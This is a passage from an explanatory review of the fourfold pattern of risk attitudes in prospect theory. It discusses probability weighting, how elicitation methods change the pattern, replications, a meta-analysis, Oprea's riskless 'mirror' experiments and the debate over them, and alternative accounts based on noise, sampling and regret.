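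Real lotteries also have much longer odds than those Tversky and Kahneman studied. They found that their weighting function fits well between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Under their formula, a one-in-ten-million chance of $10 million would be worth about $140, or about $56 to a buyer who counts the price as a loss, although its expected value is $1. Overweighting small probabilities can help explain why people buy lottery tickets, but the 1992 formula does not reliably predict what they would pay.

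### When the pattern disappears

Probability weighting explains most of the pattern for likely gains and losses. The value function's curve alone would lower the value of a 95% chance of $100 only from $95 to $94.30. For unlikely gains and losses, the curve has the opposite effect to weighting, so the pattern appears only if weighting has the stronger effect. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund note in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* that weighting alone would produce the whole pattern if the value function were straight.

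With a power function, people seek risk for an unlikely gain only if w(p) is greater than p^α, where α is the exponent of the value function. At 5% and with an exponent of 0.88, the weight must exceed 0.072, and it is 0.132. A smaller exponent bends the curve more and raises the threshold. If the weights stay the same, changing the exponent has these effects on the value of a 5% chance:

| Exponent | 5% chance of gaining $100 | 5% chance of losing $100 | Pattern |
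|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | $10.0 (risk seeking) | −$8.3 (risk averse) | Fourfold |
| 0.70 | $5.5 (risk seeking) | −$4.4 (risk seeking) | Risk seeking for all losses |
| 0.50 | $1.7 (risk averse) | −$1.2 (risk seeking) | Simple gain-loss view |

At an exponent of 0.5 (the square-root curve), people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses at probabilities of both 5% and 95%. Prospect theory therefore allows both the simple gain-loss view and the fourfold pattern, and its general assumptions about the shapes of the two functions do not determine which one holds.

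The pattern also disappears at intermediate probabilities. With the 1992 medians, the switch between risk seeking and risk aversion comes at a probability of about 24% for both gains and losses. The students' answers are consistent with this, since their median certainty equivalent was $25 for a 25% chance of winning $100 and −$23.50 for a 25% chance of losing $100.

Estimates from other settings can differ greatly. Annaswamy and Nair (2022), in *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, report a survey of 955 people in the Boston area, who compared a shared ride of uncertain length with more predictable transport. The median exponents were about 0.22 for gains and 0.36 for losses. Combined with the survey's median weighting parameters, these imply that a 5% chance of gaining 100 units is worth less than 0.1 units, and a 5% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a sure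 loss of 4.2. Travelers with these parameters would be risk-averse for unlikely gains and slightly risk-seeking for unlikely losses. The units combine time and money, and the medians need not describe any one traveler. Still, a designer who used the 1992 parameters in a ride-sharing system would predict the opposite attitude to unlikely gains.

Individual choices also suggest a mixture of patterns. Scholten and Read had 255 people in one experiment and 569 in another choose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The gambles carried a 5% or 95% chance of gaining or losing $100. In both experiments, the groups as a whole showed the fourfold pattern, but only 28% and 26% of individuals made all four predicted choices, though this was far more than the 6% expected from random choice.

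Another 16% and 14% avoided risk for both gains but made the predicted choices for losses. This fits prospect theory if probability weighting outweighs the curvature of the value function for unlikely losses but not for unlikely gains. The other two patterns the theory allows, risk seeking for both losses and the simple gain-loss pattern, were about as common as expected from random choice. Nearly half the participants fit none of the four patterns. The next section discusses how preferences are elicited, because Harbaugh and colleagues found the fourfold pattern when people stated prices but not when they made choices of this kind.

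### The rival pattern over stake size

Markowitz's fourfold pattern, in which people gamble only for small gains and large losses, depends on the size of the stake. His questions all used a one-in-ten chance, so changes in probability cannot explain the pattern.

CPT with a power function cannot produce this pattern. With an exponent of 0.88, ten times as much money is always about 7.6 times as valuable, whether the amounts are cents or millions. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, so a one-in-ten chance of ten times the money is about 1.4 times (0.186 × 7.6) as valuable as the sure amount at every stake. This version of CPT therefore predicts that a person who gives up a sure $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $10 will also give up a sure $1 million for a one-in-ten chance of $10 million.

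Scholten and Read show that prospect theory can produce the pattern if the value function has decreasing elasticity, so that multiplying an amount by ten increases its value by a smaller proportion when the amount is already large. A logarithmic curve has this property. Suppose the value of a gain of x dollars is log(1 + x/100). Then $1 is almost ten times as valuable as 10 cents, but $10 million is only 1.25 times as valuable as $1 million. If a 10% chance keeps its weight of 0.186, people will choose a 10% chance of $1 over a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million over a 10% chance of $10 million. The mirror image of this curve produces Markowitz's pattern for losses.

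Tversky and Kahneman's data contain slight evidence of the same effect for gains. The students' median certainty equivalent was $10 for a 1% chance of $200 and only $12 for a 1% chance of $400, although a power function implies that doubling the prize should double the certainty equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that certainty equivalents for gains rose somewhat more slowly than the stakes, but considered the power function a good approximation.

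The effect is much clearer over a wider range of stakes. Scholten and Read offered 189 people hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. As the sure gain rose from $0.25 to $25,000, 75% of participants switched from gambling to playing safe. But after Scholten and Read had assigned most of the inconsistent participants to the closest pattern, only 20% of the sample fit Markowitz's predictions for both gains and losses. Another 28% switched as predicted for gains but played safe with losses of every size.

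Even odds are a harder test for prospect theory. The theory gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, so probability weighting and the curvature of the value function both favor playing safe with gains and gambling with losses, whatever the stake. When Scholten and Read offered 255 people a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of twice as much, only 1% followed this prediction throughout. For gains, 60% again switched from gambling to playing safe as the stakes rose. Decreasing elasticity can explain their gambles at small stakes only if they gave the 50% chance a weight above 0.5.

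Scholten and Read therefore allowed people to differ in both functions, and let some of them overweight even a 50% chance. In their experiment with 569 participants, this version fit the choices of 62% at one-in-ten odds and 51% at even odds. Prospect theory with decreasing elasticity but the usual weighting fit 31% and 2%. Part of the improvement comes from the new version permitting more patterns of choice, but it also passed a test it could have failed. Some participants played safe with all losses at one of the two odds and gambled only with small losses at the other. The new version predicted that they would play safe throughout at one-in-ten odds and gamble with small losses at even odds, and 86% of them did.

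## How the pattern depends on the way people are asked

Prospect theory assumes what economists call procedure invariance, meaning that a person's attitude to a gamble stays the same however a researcher asks about it. The 1992 estimates came from comparing gambles with a series of sure amounts. If procedure invariance holds, researchers should find the same fourfold pattern when they ask people for a price or offer them a single choice.

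### Six gambles, priced and chosen

Harbaugh and colleagues tested this with 96 students at the University of New Mexico. Each of the six gambles had a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of gaining or losing $20. Before each task, the experimenter counted out $22 in one-dollar bills and put them in front of the student. At the end, one randomly selected decision from each task counted for real money.

In the choice task, students chose between each gamble and its expected value. In the price task, they stated the most they would pay to play a gamble with a gain, or to avoid one with a loss. A random draw then set the price. A student paid that price if it was no higher than her stated maximum, and otherwise paid nothing. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised this rule. It gives students a reason to state their true maximum, because they may pay more than the deal is worth to them if they overstate it,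 or miss a good price if they understate it.

Sixty-four students did the choice task first and 32 did the price task first. None of them knew a second task would follow. The table shows each group's first answers.

| Gamble | Expected value | Average price | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining $20 | $2 | $4.90 | 50% |
| 40% chance of gaining $20 | $8 | $8.10 | 39% |
| 80% chance of gaining $20 | $16 | $12.20 | 56% |
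| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | −$5.70 | 69% |
| 40% chance of losing $20 | −$8 | −$9.60 | 56% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | −$12.60 | 41% |

The average prices show all four parts of the pattern. The evidence is weakest for the unlikely gain, where the median price was exactly $2. Ten of the 32 students gave prices that fit the whole pattern, and no other combination of attitudes had more than four students.

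The students' choices do not show the pattern. Four of the 64 students made all four predicted choices, the number expected from coin flips, and seven made all four opposite choices. Harbaugh and colleagues call the choices indistinguishable from random. That is nearly right, but a significant majority (69%) took the gamble on the unlikely loss, which prospect theory predicts people will avoid.

Someone who would pay $5.70 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20 should be glad to avoid it for $2, the expected loss. Such prices give little reason to think that people chose at random because they were almost indifferent between a gamble and its expected value. Carelessness is also a poor explanation, because the results persisted after students laid out all twelve decisions together and had a chance to change them.

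To make the tasks more alike, Harbaugh and colleagues then asked 32 new students whether they would give up a gamble's expected value to play it. The students could also answer that they didn't care, but few did. None of the 32 made all four predicted choices, and the most common combination was the exact opposite of the prediction. When the same students priced the gambles, their prices showed the pattern again.

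### Why a price could differ from a choice

Most people have little practice in pricing gambles, so they may use a rule of thumb. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that a person might start halfway between the best and worst outcomes and then move somewhat toward the likelier one. Someone who averaged the halfway point of $10 with the expected value would give prices of $6, $9 and $13 for the three probabilities, whether the $20 was a gain or a loss. The students' average prices for losses were $5.70, $9.60 and $12.60. A rule that involves no attitude to risk can therefore produce the whole pattern.

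The price scale also has a minimum and a maximum, so a student who values a gamble at $2 has much more room to err upward than downward, while errors about a gamble worth $16 are more likely to be too low. Pricing is harder than choosing, too, and researchers dispute whether complexity itself creates the pattern.

Another difference is that a student who buys a gamble and wins nothing has lost the price she paid. Loss aversion may therefore lower the prices students give for gains, which could contribute to risk aversion for likely gains but would work against risk seeking for unlikely ones. A general tendency to overprice gambles doesn't explain the results either, because students switched between risk aversion and risk seeking in both directions.

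### Money and years of life

*Your money and your life* (Oliver, 2018) used larger imaginary stakes and questions closer to real decisions. Sixty postgraduates played plaintiffs and defendants in lawsuits over £20,000, with a 90% or 10% chance that the plaintiff would win. As plaintiffs, they stated the smallest settlement they would accept, and as defendants, the largest they would pay. When the plaintiff had a 90% chance of winning, 84% of the people who were not risk neutral in either role were risk averse as plaintiffs and risk seeking as defendants. When the chance was 10%, the reverse combination was the most common, at 47%. These figures are from when people imagined having no other money, and the results were similar when they imagined having £100,000.

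Another 60 people valued investments. At £100, 32% of those who could be classified showed the whole fourfold pattern, but only 10% did at £10,000 and 9% at £1 million. The pattern was again weakest for unlikely outcomes. Participants in both studies earned a little money based on their answers, but learned how little only afterward.

For health, a third group of 60 people imagined an illness that would kill them within days. One treatment gave them a 90% chance of living 36 more months, and they stated how many months a treatment with a guaranteed result would have to offer instead. In the loss version, they imagined that they would normally live another 36 months but now had a 90% chance of losing them all, and they stated how many months they would give up for certain to avoid that risk. Other questions varied the odds and the number of months. A few weeks before or after, the same people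 also chose between each risky treatment and a guaranteed number of months equal to its expected value. All the questions were hypothetical.

| Months at stake | Whole fourfold pattern, valuations | Whole fourfold pattern, choices | Fit expected utility, valuations | Fit expected utility, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| 180 | 41% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 480 | 36% | 10% | 2% | 33% |

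The percentages for valuations leave out people who gave risk-neutral answers. Counting everyone lowers the first column to 53%, 35% and 28%, which are still far above the percentages in the second. In choices, "fit expected utility" means the person avoided risk in all four cases.

Oliver suggests that people who must state a number of months fix on the treatment's best outcome and adjust too little for its low probability. For losses, asking people how much life they would give up may trigger loss aversion and make them reluctant to accept a certain loss.

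His participants' choices became more cautious, while Harbaugh's students became more willing to gamble on unlikely losses. In other experiments, choices showed more of the predicted pattern. Scholten and Read's groups showed all four parts, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's students gambled more on likely losses than on likely gains. Switching from prices to choices weakens the fourfold pattern, but what replaces it differs across these experiments.

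### Lists of sure amounts

Many experimenters use choice lists, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992. In each row, people choose between the same gamble and a different sure amount, so the list might seem to avoid the problems of asking people to price the gamble.

Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, presented the same choices in lists and one at a time. The lists produced a clear fourfold pattern. When the choices were presented separately, people were risk averse for unlikely gains and risk seeking for unlikely losses, the opposite of what the pattern predicts. Because the choices were identical, the difference must come from how they were presented.

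In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland also found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list. In Freeman and Mayraz (2018), *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, the difference remained when people knew which choice would count for payment. More risk taking in lists could explain the result for unlikely gains, but it cannot explain why lists make people more cautious about unlikely losses.

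Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, propose that the fourfold pattern is due solely to the particular sure amounts used. Tversky and Kahneman spaced theirs logarithmically, so that each was a fixed multiple of the one before. For a 1% chance of winning £400, this method gives £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. Five of these seven amounts are above the gamble's expected value of £4. For a 99% chance, the expected value is £396, and six of the seven are below it. Kusev and colleagues argue that people form their preferences during the task, and that the unbalanced amounts push them toward risk seeking in the first case and risk aversion in the second. For losses, the imbalance has the opposite effect.

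To test the idea, they gave 240 members of UK online panels hypothetical choices with two sets of sure amounts. One set was spaced logarithmically, and the other was spaced evenly around the expected value, for example from £0.40 to £7.60 in steps of £1.20. The table shows how often the resulting certainty equivalents implied risk aversion.

| Prospects | Logarithmic amounts | Evenly spaced amounts |
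|---|---|---|
| Gains, probability 1–25% | 31% | 87% on average for all gains |
| Gains, probability 50–99% | 82% | |
| Losses, probability 1–25% | 68% | 21% on average for all losses |
| Losses, probability 50–99% | 19% | |

With evenly spaced amounts, probability had no significant effect, and the fourfold pattern gave way to the simple gain-loss view.

But the logarithmic half of this experiment has its own flaw. Kusev and colleagues scored answers as in the 1992 study, by the midpoint between the highest rejected and lowest accepted amounts. At 1%, someone who always picks the option with the better average would reject £2.70 and accept £7.30, so she would score £5 and count as risk seeking. At 99%, she would reject £147.30 and accept £400, so she would score about £274 and count as risk averse. She would count as risk averse at four of the five higher probabilities for gains, or 80%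 of the time, close to the 82% in the table. The wide gaps between the amounts can therefore create the pattern through scoring, without influencing anyone's preferences.

Tversky and Kahneman's second set of amounts, which were more closely spaced, reduced this error, though the first set may still have influenced the students. Random answers are another problem. Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, shows that noise in choice lists can look like a preference. But the spacing of the amounts cannot be the only cause of the fourfold pattern, because Harbaugh's and Oliver's participants produced it by stating values without a list.

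A small study with real money is also hard to reconcile with the scaling argument. In *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China*, Tan, Li and Zhang (2021) gave lists to 37 villagers from an isolated, largely non-industrial society. The villagers were risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk averse for unlikely losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts, and these attitudes weakened but did not reverse when the probability was 50%. Six of the ten sure amounts in each list were better than the gamble's expected value. By Kusev's argument, this should have encouraged risk seeking for both gains and losses, but the villagers were mostly risk averse for losses.

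### The 1979 problems in 19 countries

The original evidence for prospect theory came from single choices, so the effect of lists does not explain it. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Everyone answered all the problems online, in random order. The money was hypothetical, as in 1979, and the researchers scaled the amounts to typical household income in each country.

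Sixteen problems had a significant majority for one option in 1979, and 15 of them had a significant majority for the same option when the researchers pooled the data from all countries. Within individual countries, 81% of the results replicated. Of the effects, 77% were smaller than in the original study.

The researchers also compared pairs of problems, since most of the 1979 argument depends on how answers change from one problem to another. In the combined data, 12 of 13 comparisons replicated. The reflection effect replicated least reliably, in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other effects replicated everywhere.

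Reflection failed only at low probabilities. It appeared in all 19 countries for an 80% chance of 4,000 against a sure 3,000, and for a 45% chance of 6,000 against a 90% chance of 3,000. It appeared in 84% of countries when the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%, and in 63% for a 0.1% chance of 5,000 against a sure 5. For a 20% chance of 4,000 against a 25% chance of 3,000, it appeared in only 16%. In 1979, 65% of people given that last choice took the larger amount for gains and 42% took it for losses. In the 19-country study, both shares were 51%.

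This replication supports prospect theory's general account of choice better than it supports the fourfold pattern, which differs from the simple gain-loss view at low probabilities. Only the problems that pair a 0.1% chance of 5,000 with a sure 5 compare an unlikely outcome with its expected value. That comparison was not significant among the quarter of participants recruited through a paid online platform, although it replicated among the others.

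Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91% of individual choices. This is an easy test because the 91% includes every choice that also fits expected utility. Only 47% of choices fit prospect theory alone. The researchers also counted, for each person, the comparisons in which the answers fit only prospect theory, and the most common count was five out of 13.

An effect that replicates well when people choose between options may disappear when they value each option separately. Many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but when both probabilities are divided by four, they prefer the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Alós-Ferrer reports that McGranaghan and colleagues found little evidence of this effect in valuations in 2024. The choices depart from expected utility but the valuations mostly do not, which is the reverse of what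 Harbaugh and Oliver found for the fourfold pattern.

*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) replicated a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1986. It found that 84% of participants were risk averse for gains and 56% for losses. People took more risks with losses, but most were still risk averse.

### What 812 estimates have in common

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They converted most of the estimates to a common weighting function:

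w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

As in the 1992 formula, a γ below 1 produces the inverted S. The additional parameter δ raises or lowers the whole curve. On average, γ was 0.68 and δ was 0.98. The value function's exponent averaged 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the function bends more than the 1992 version, which had an exponent of 0.88.

These averages confirm the shapes of both functions but do not quite produce the fourfold pattern. With them, a 5% chance of gaining $100 is worth about $4.10, and a 5% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $4.90. Both values imply a mild version of the simple gain-loss view. Averages across separate studies may not describe any one group, but these are a reason not to treat the 1992 medians as typical.

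The method of asking was the strongest predictor of the estimates. Lists that measure certainty equivalents gave straighter value functions than single choices did, with exponents about 0.25 higher, and a γ about 0.17 lower. Both differences strengthen the fourfold pattern. Studies that use lists may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that lists cause these differences, but the experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues also suggests that they do.

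Much of the variation has no known source. Together, the recorded features of the studies explain about half of the variation in the value function's curvature and only about a fifth of the variation in γ and δ. Imai and colleagues are nearly certain that a new study would again find γ below 1, but can say little about how large γ would be.

They left out loss aversion because Brown, Imai and colleagues had already analyzed 607 estimates of it from 150 articles. The average loss-aversion factor was 1.955, below the 2.25 estimated in 1992, and few features of the studies were strongly related to it. Loss aversion may therefore depend less on the method, but the fourfold pattern's predictions don't depend on loss aversion.

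### From a questionnaire to two buttons

Harbaugh and colleagues use the example of a car buyer to illustrate the practical problem. If the dealer offers a safety feature at an extra cost, she has to put a price on avoiding an unlikely loss, and may pay generously for it. If she instead chooses between a car with the feature and a cheaper one without it, she may take the cheaper car.

An AI system that advises investors faces the same difficulty if it measures their risk attitudes with prices or lists and then offers them two buttons, sell and hold. The 1992 medians imply that an 80% chance of losing $20 is as bad as a sure loss of about $12.70. Harbaugh's students offered $12.60 on average to avoid this gamble, so the formula predicts their average price almost exactly. It also implies that they would rather gamble than lose $16 for certain, yet when other students from the same university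 had to choose, 59% took the sure loss. The difference also appeared within individuals. About three quarters of participants offered less than $16 to avoid the gamble, but half of them chose to lose $16 when given the choice directly.

A designer who wants to predict which button people press should therefore test the model on choices between the same two buttons, with similar stakes and time pressure, even if it fits the questionnaire answers well.

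## Whether the pattern reflects preference or error

If a person's attitude to a gamble changes with how a researcher asks about it, she may not have a settled taste for risk. She may instead find gambles hard to value and make errors that form a pattern. If she overpaid for a lottery ticket because she misjudged its value, she would probably like to know, but if she bought it because she enjoys long shots, there is no error to correct.

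### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for the fourfold pattern in payments that involve no risk. He described each payment using 100 boxes. Suppose 10 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. If a computer opens one box at random and pays out its contents, the participant faces a lottery with a 10% chance of $25. If the computer instead adds up the contents of all the boxes and divides by 100, the participant receives $2.50 for certain. Oprea calls this second version the lottery's deterministic mirror.

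In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued both versions by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure amounts. In most tasks, 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% of the boxes held gains or losses of $25, and the rest were empty. The other tasks used half-and-half sets and mixtures of gains and losses.

Oprea's argument rests on a mirror having only one correct value: a person who values a certain $2.50 at anything else loses money, whatever she thinks of risk. Yet average valuations of the mirrors showed all four parts of the fourfold pattern. Departures from expected value were 97% as large as for the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong.

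Oprea also compared individuals, since similar behavior with lotteries and mirrors could have different causes. People who made larger errors with mirrors in the direction prospect theory predicts also departed further from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.62). By his classification, 82% showed the predicted pattern with mirrors, which involve no risk, and only 14% showed it with lotteries but not mirrors. He concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of combining amounts and probabilities into a single value, and that economists should not treat it as evidence of what is good for people.

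Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem at all. The difficulty does not seem to be arithmetic, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. When he tested 113 students with payments five times as high, the pattern shrank for both lotteries and mirrors. Switching from lists to stated prices changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk by turning lotteries into mirrors.

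### Did people understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalyzed the data and concluded that the experiment had confused most participants, as Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, median valuations for mirrors were at or near expected value, while those for lotteries followed prospect theory.

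In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25 or gave a similarly incoherent answer, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Banki and colleagues put the rate of such dominance violations at 5 to 10 times that of previous studies.

Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern because, as in Harbaugh's price task, a value near one end of the scale leaves more room to err toward the other end. A person who guesses about lotteries probably guesses about mirrors too, so guessing could also explain why people's answers to the two are correlated.

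Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result for mirrors disappears only in the medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuations still show the pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. The medians don't show this because many people valued the mirrors correctly, while about 75% of the errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. If 55 people in 100 value a mirror correctly, 34 value it too highly and 11 too low, the median is correct, but the mean may be well above the true value.

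He also objected to discarding three quarters of the sample. The questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people went through them. Only 12% of all errors occurred on the final question and were consistent with confusing the two payment rules.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If people picked answers uniformly at random from a list running from $0 to $25, 90% of their answers would err in the predicted direction at probabilities of 10% and 90%, and 75% would at probabilities of 25% and 75%. Oprea can accept some guessing, because he regards low-effort answers as a response to complexity. But then his results reveal little about earlier experiments unless participants in those experiments guessed as often, and the rates of incoherent answers suggest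 they did not.

Single choices are a better test because guessing produces an even split, not a fourfold pattern, but the results conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices about mirrors and lotteries. In Wu's experiment, people gambled more often on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. But only about half took the 10% lottery, so this result doesn't clearly support prospect theory either.

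### The 2026 experiments

The most extensive new evidence comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a plain amount of money and a stated percentage chance of $30. In the riskless version, the second option paid that percentage of $30 for certain. The plain amount was $1 above the other option's average payment in half the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who always took the higher average would choose the plain amount 50% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose it.

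| Condition | Risky version | Riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| People described the payments after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| People described the payments before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Display and quiz modeled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same, with reminders that the task involved no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Only people who made no quiz errors, with or without reminders | 81% | 49% |

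Errors that looked like risk aversion nearly vanished when people understood that there was no risk, but risk aversion in the real gambles did not. When people described the payments before choosing, they wrongly described 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. They chose the plain amount in 71% of the tasks they misdescribed this way and in 53% of the other riskless tasks.

These experiments also weaken two of Oprea's replies. People who made quiz errors were more likely to misunderstand later, even though they had received corrections. And if these people were merely inattentive and took the same shortcuts everywhere, they should have been more risk averse in the real gambles too. They were slightly less risk averse, although Oprea found the opposite in his own data.

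Confusion about the payment rule now seems the likelier explanation for most of the pattern in mirrors. But Bernheim and colleagues studied risk aversion over small gains and a related effect, not the full fourfold pattern. And even if mirrors are a poor test, people may still misvalue lotteries. Oprea has said he will reply more fully to a published version of the comment by Banki and colleagues.

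### Two meanings of "preference"

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's reasoning is flawed even if the data are sound. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general principles of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature. They therefore expected similar patterns in choices without risk, and finding one in Oprea's riskless mirrors would support them. Wakker notes that just as humans share most of their genes with other apes and are still human, attitudes to risk can share a cause with other attitudes and still be attitudes to risk.

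Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Economists usually call whatever people choose their preference, but Oprea reserves the term for rankings that reflect a person's welfare. The view that the fourfold pattern is not a preference in this sense predates Oprea. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

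Wakker and Oprea therefore agree that the pattern is a poor guide to what people should want. Wakker objects to the idea that complexity replaces probability weighting, because complexity may be the reason people weight probabilities as they do. Oprea's 2025 reply comes close to this position, since it presents his experiment as evidence for an old idea that prospect theory describes mental shortcuts.

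### Noisy estimates

One such shortcut starts from uncertainty about one's own judgment. A person may read "5%" correctly but have only a vague sense of how much that chance should count. If her impression is unreliable, she can reduce her average error by moving it toward a reasonable initial guess. In Bayesian statistics, the simplest rule for doing this is

estimate = guess + k × (impression − guess), with k = g² / (g² + s²).

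Here g measures how far the right answer typically is from the guess, and s measures the noise in the impression. More noise makes k smaller, which moves the estimate closer to the guess.

Suppose the guess is 25%, g is 20 percentage points and s is 10, so k is 400/500, or 0.8. A stated 5% then becomes 9% on average, and a stated 95% becomes 81%. If she values money in proportion to its amount, a 5% chance of gaining $100 is worth $9 to her and a 95% chance is worth $81. The same chances of losing $100 are as bad to her as sure losses of $9 and $81. She shows the whole fourfold pattern without liking or disliking risk. These values are close to the medians for Tversky and Kahneman's students, except that the students valued the unlikely gain more highly.

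The match gives the account less support than it seems to, because the guess of 25% comes from the probability at which those students switched between risk seeking and risk aversion. But the account also predicts that people who are less sure of their judgments should show a stronger pattern, and this prediction doesn't depend on the 25% figure. Enke and Graeber (2026) report in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* that people who are less certain which decision is best for them do show more probability weighting when they state certainty equivalents.

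The weighting also reverses when people state a probability instead of an amount, and this reversal is again related to uncertainty. Suppose someone is asked what chance of winning $100 is as good as a sure $5. If she shifts her answer from 5% toward the middle of the scale, to 9%, she appears to underweight small probabilities. A pull toward the middle of the scale can explain both results, while a fixed weighting function cannot.

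Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, apply a more elaborate version of the rule to the value of an option instead of its probability. In their model, each further step of thought reduces the influence of the initial guess, so people in a hurry should show the fourfold pattern more strongly. They cite an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues in which time pressure made people more risk averse for gains and more risk seeking for losses. This result doesn't show that hurried people take more long shots, so it supports the simple gain-loss view as much as the fourfold pattern.

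### A few imagined outcomes

People might also judge a gamble by imagining a few of its outcomes. If they imagined each outcome as often as it occurs, they would usually overlook a 5% chance of $100. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu therefore proposed that people imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur and give each one less weight to compensate. In their model, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from the average.

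Suppose a person is choosing between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, with utility equal to money. The gamble pays either $95 more than the sure amount or $5 less. Since 0.05 × 95 equals 0.95 × 5, she imagines winning half the time. If she imagines one win and one loss, the weights correct exactly for how often she imagines winning, and she values the gamble at $5. But a quarter of the time she imagines two wins and values it at $100, and a quarter of the time she imagines two losses and values it at nothing. Her average valuation is $27.50. For a 95% chance of $100, the same calculation gives $72.50.

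These averages show the pattern, but her choices do not, because she is as likely to favor the gamble as the sure amount. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, point out that the rule is best only for people who imagine many outcomes, and they derived one that also works for people who imagine very few. Their rule makes people imagine unremarkable outcomes slightly more often and so gives each extreme outcome a little more weight. In the example, one imagined win then outweighs one imagined loss, so she takes the gamble unless she imagines two losses.

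| Gamble, compared with its expected value | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | 73% |
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | 27% |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | 27% |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | 73% |

These figures come from applying Nobandegani and colleagues' formula to a person who imagines two outcomes and values money in proportion to its amount. The model produces the pattern without a curved value function or a taste for long shots. The paper's text describes the loss half of the pattern backwards, but the formula gives it correctly. As with Ferro and Sornette's random walk, producing the pattern is not evidence that people decide this way.

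### Regret and other feelings

The pattern could also arise because people care about how a decision will feel afterward. If the investor sells her failing shares and the price then recovers, she will regret an avoidable loss of $9,000. If she holds them and they don't recover, she will regret only the additional $1,000. The shares have a 5% chance of recovering, so holding minimizes her expected regret if the larger regret is more than 19 times as painful as the smaller one.

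In all four cases of the fourfold pattern, the unlikely event would cause the larger regret, as when someone turns down a ticket that would have won. If regret grows steeply enough with the amount, people will act to avoid it even if they judge every probability correctly. They can regret rejecting an option only if they learn, or at least imagine, how it turned out. The investor can look up the share price after selling, but someone who refuses a laboratory gamble may never find out what it would have paid.

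*Regret Theory and Risk Attitudes* derives the two predictions for gains and adds that feedback about the rejected option should strengthen both effects. In its experiment, most people tried to avoid regret, but they did not show the predicted attitudes to risk.

Lisa Posey, Anthony Kwasnica and Charles Geier tested regret and loss aversion together in *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion* (2026). They gave 228 people $17 each and had them choose repeatedly between two gambles, as Wagner (2026) reports in *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy*. In one pair, the first gamble paid $7 or lost $7, while the second began at nothing or a loss of $7 and improved by $1 each round. The better outcome always had a 75% chance. Depending on the session, people learned the results of neither gamble, only the one they chose, or both.

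People were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the improving gamble while it could still lose money (15 points for women and 8 for men). Regret had a smaller effect. When people would learn only the result of the gamble they chose, they could avoid regret by taking the improving gamble, since they would never know what the other had paid. Women were 6 points more likely to avoid a gamble they might regret, while men's choices showed no effect. Because the probabilities never changed, the experiment cannot show whether regret makes people seek risk at low probabilities and avoid it at high ones.

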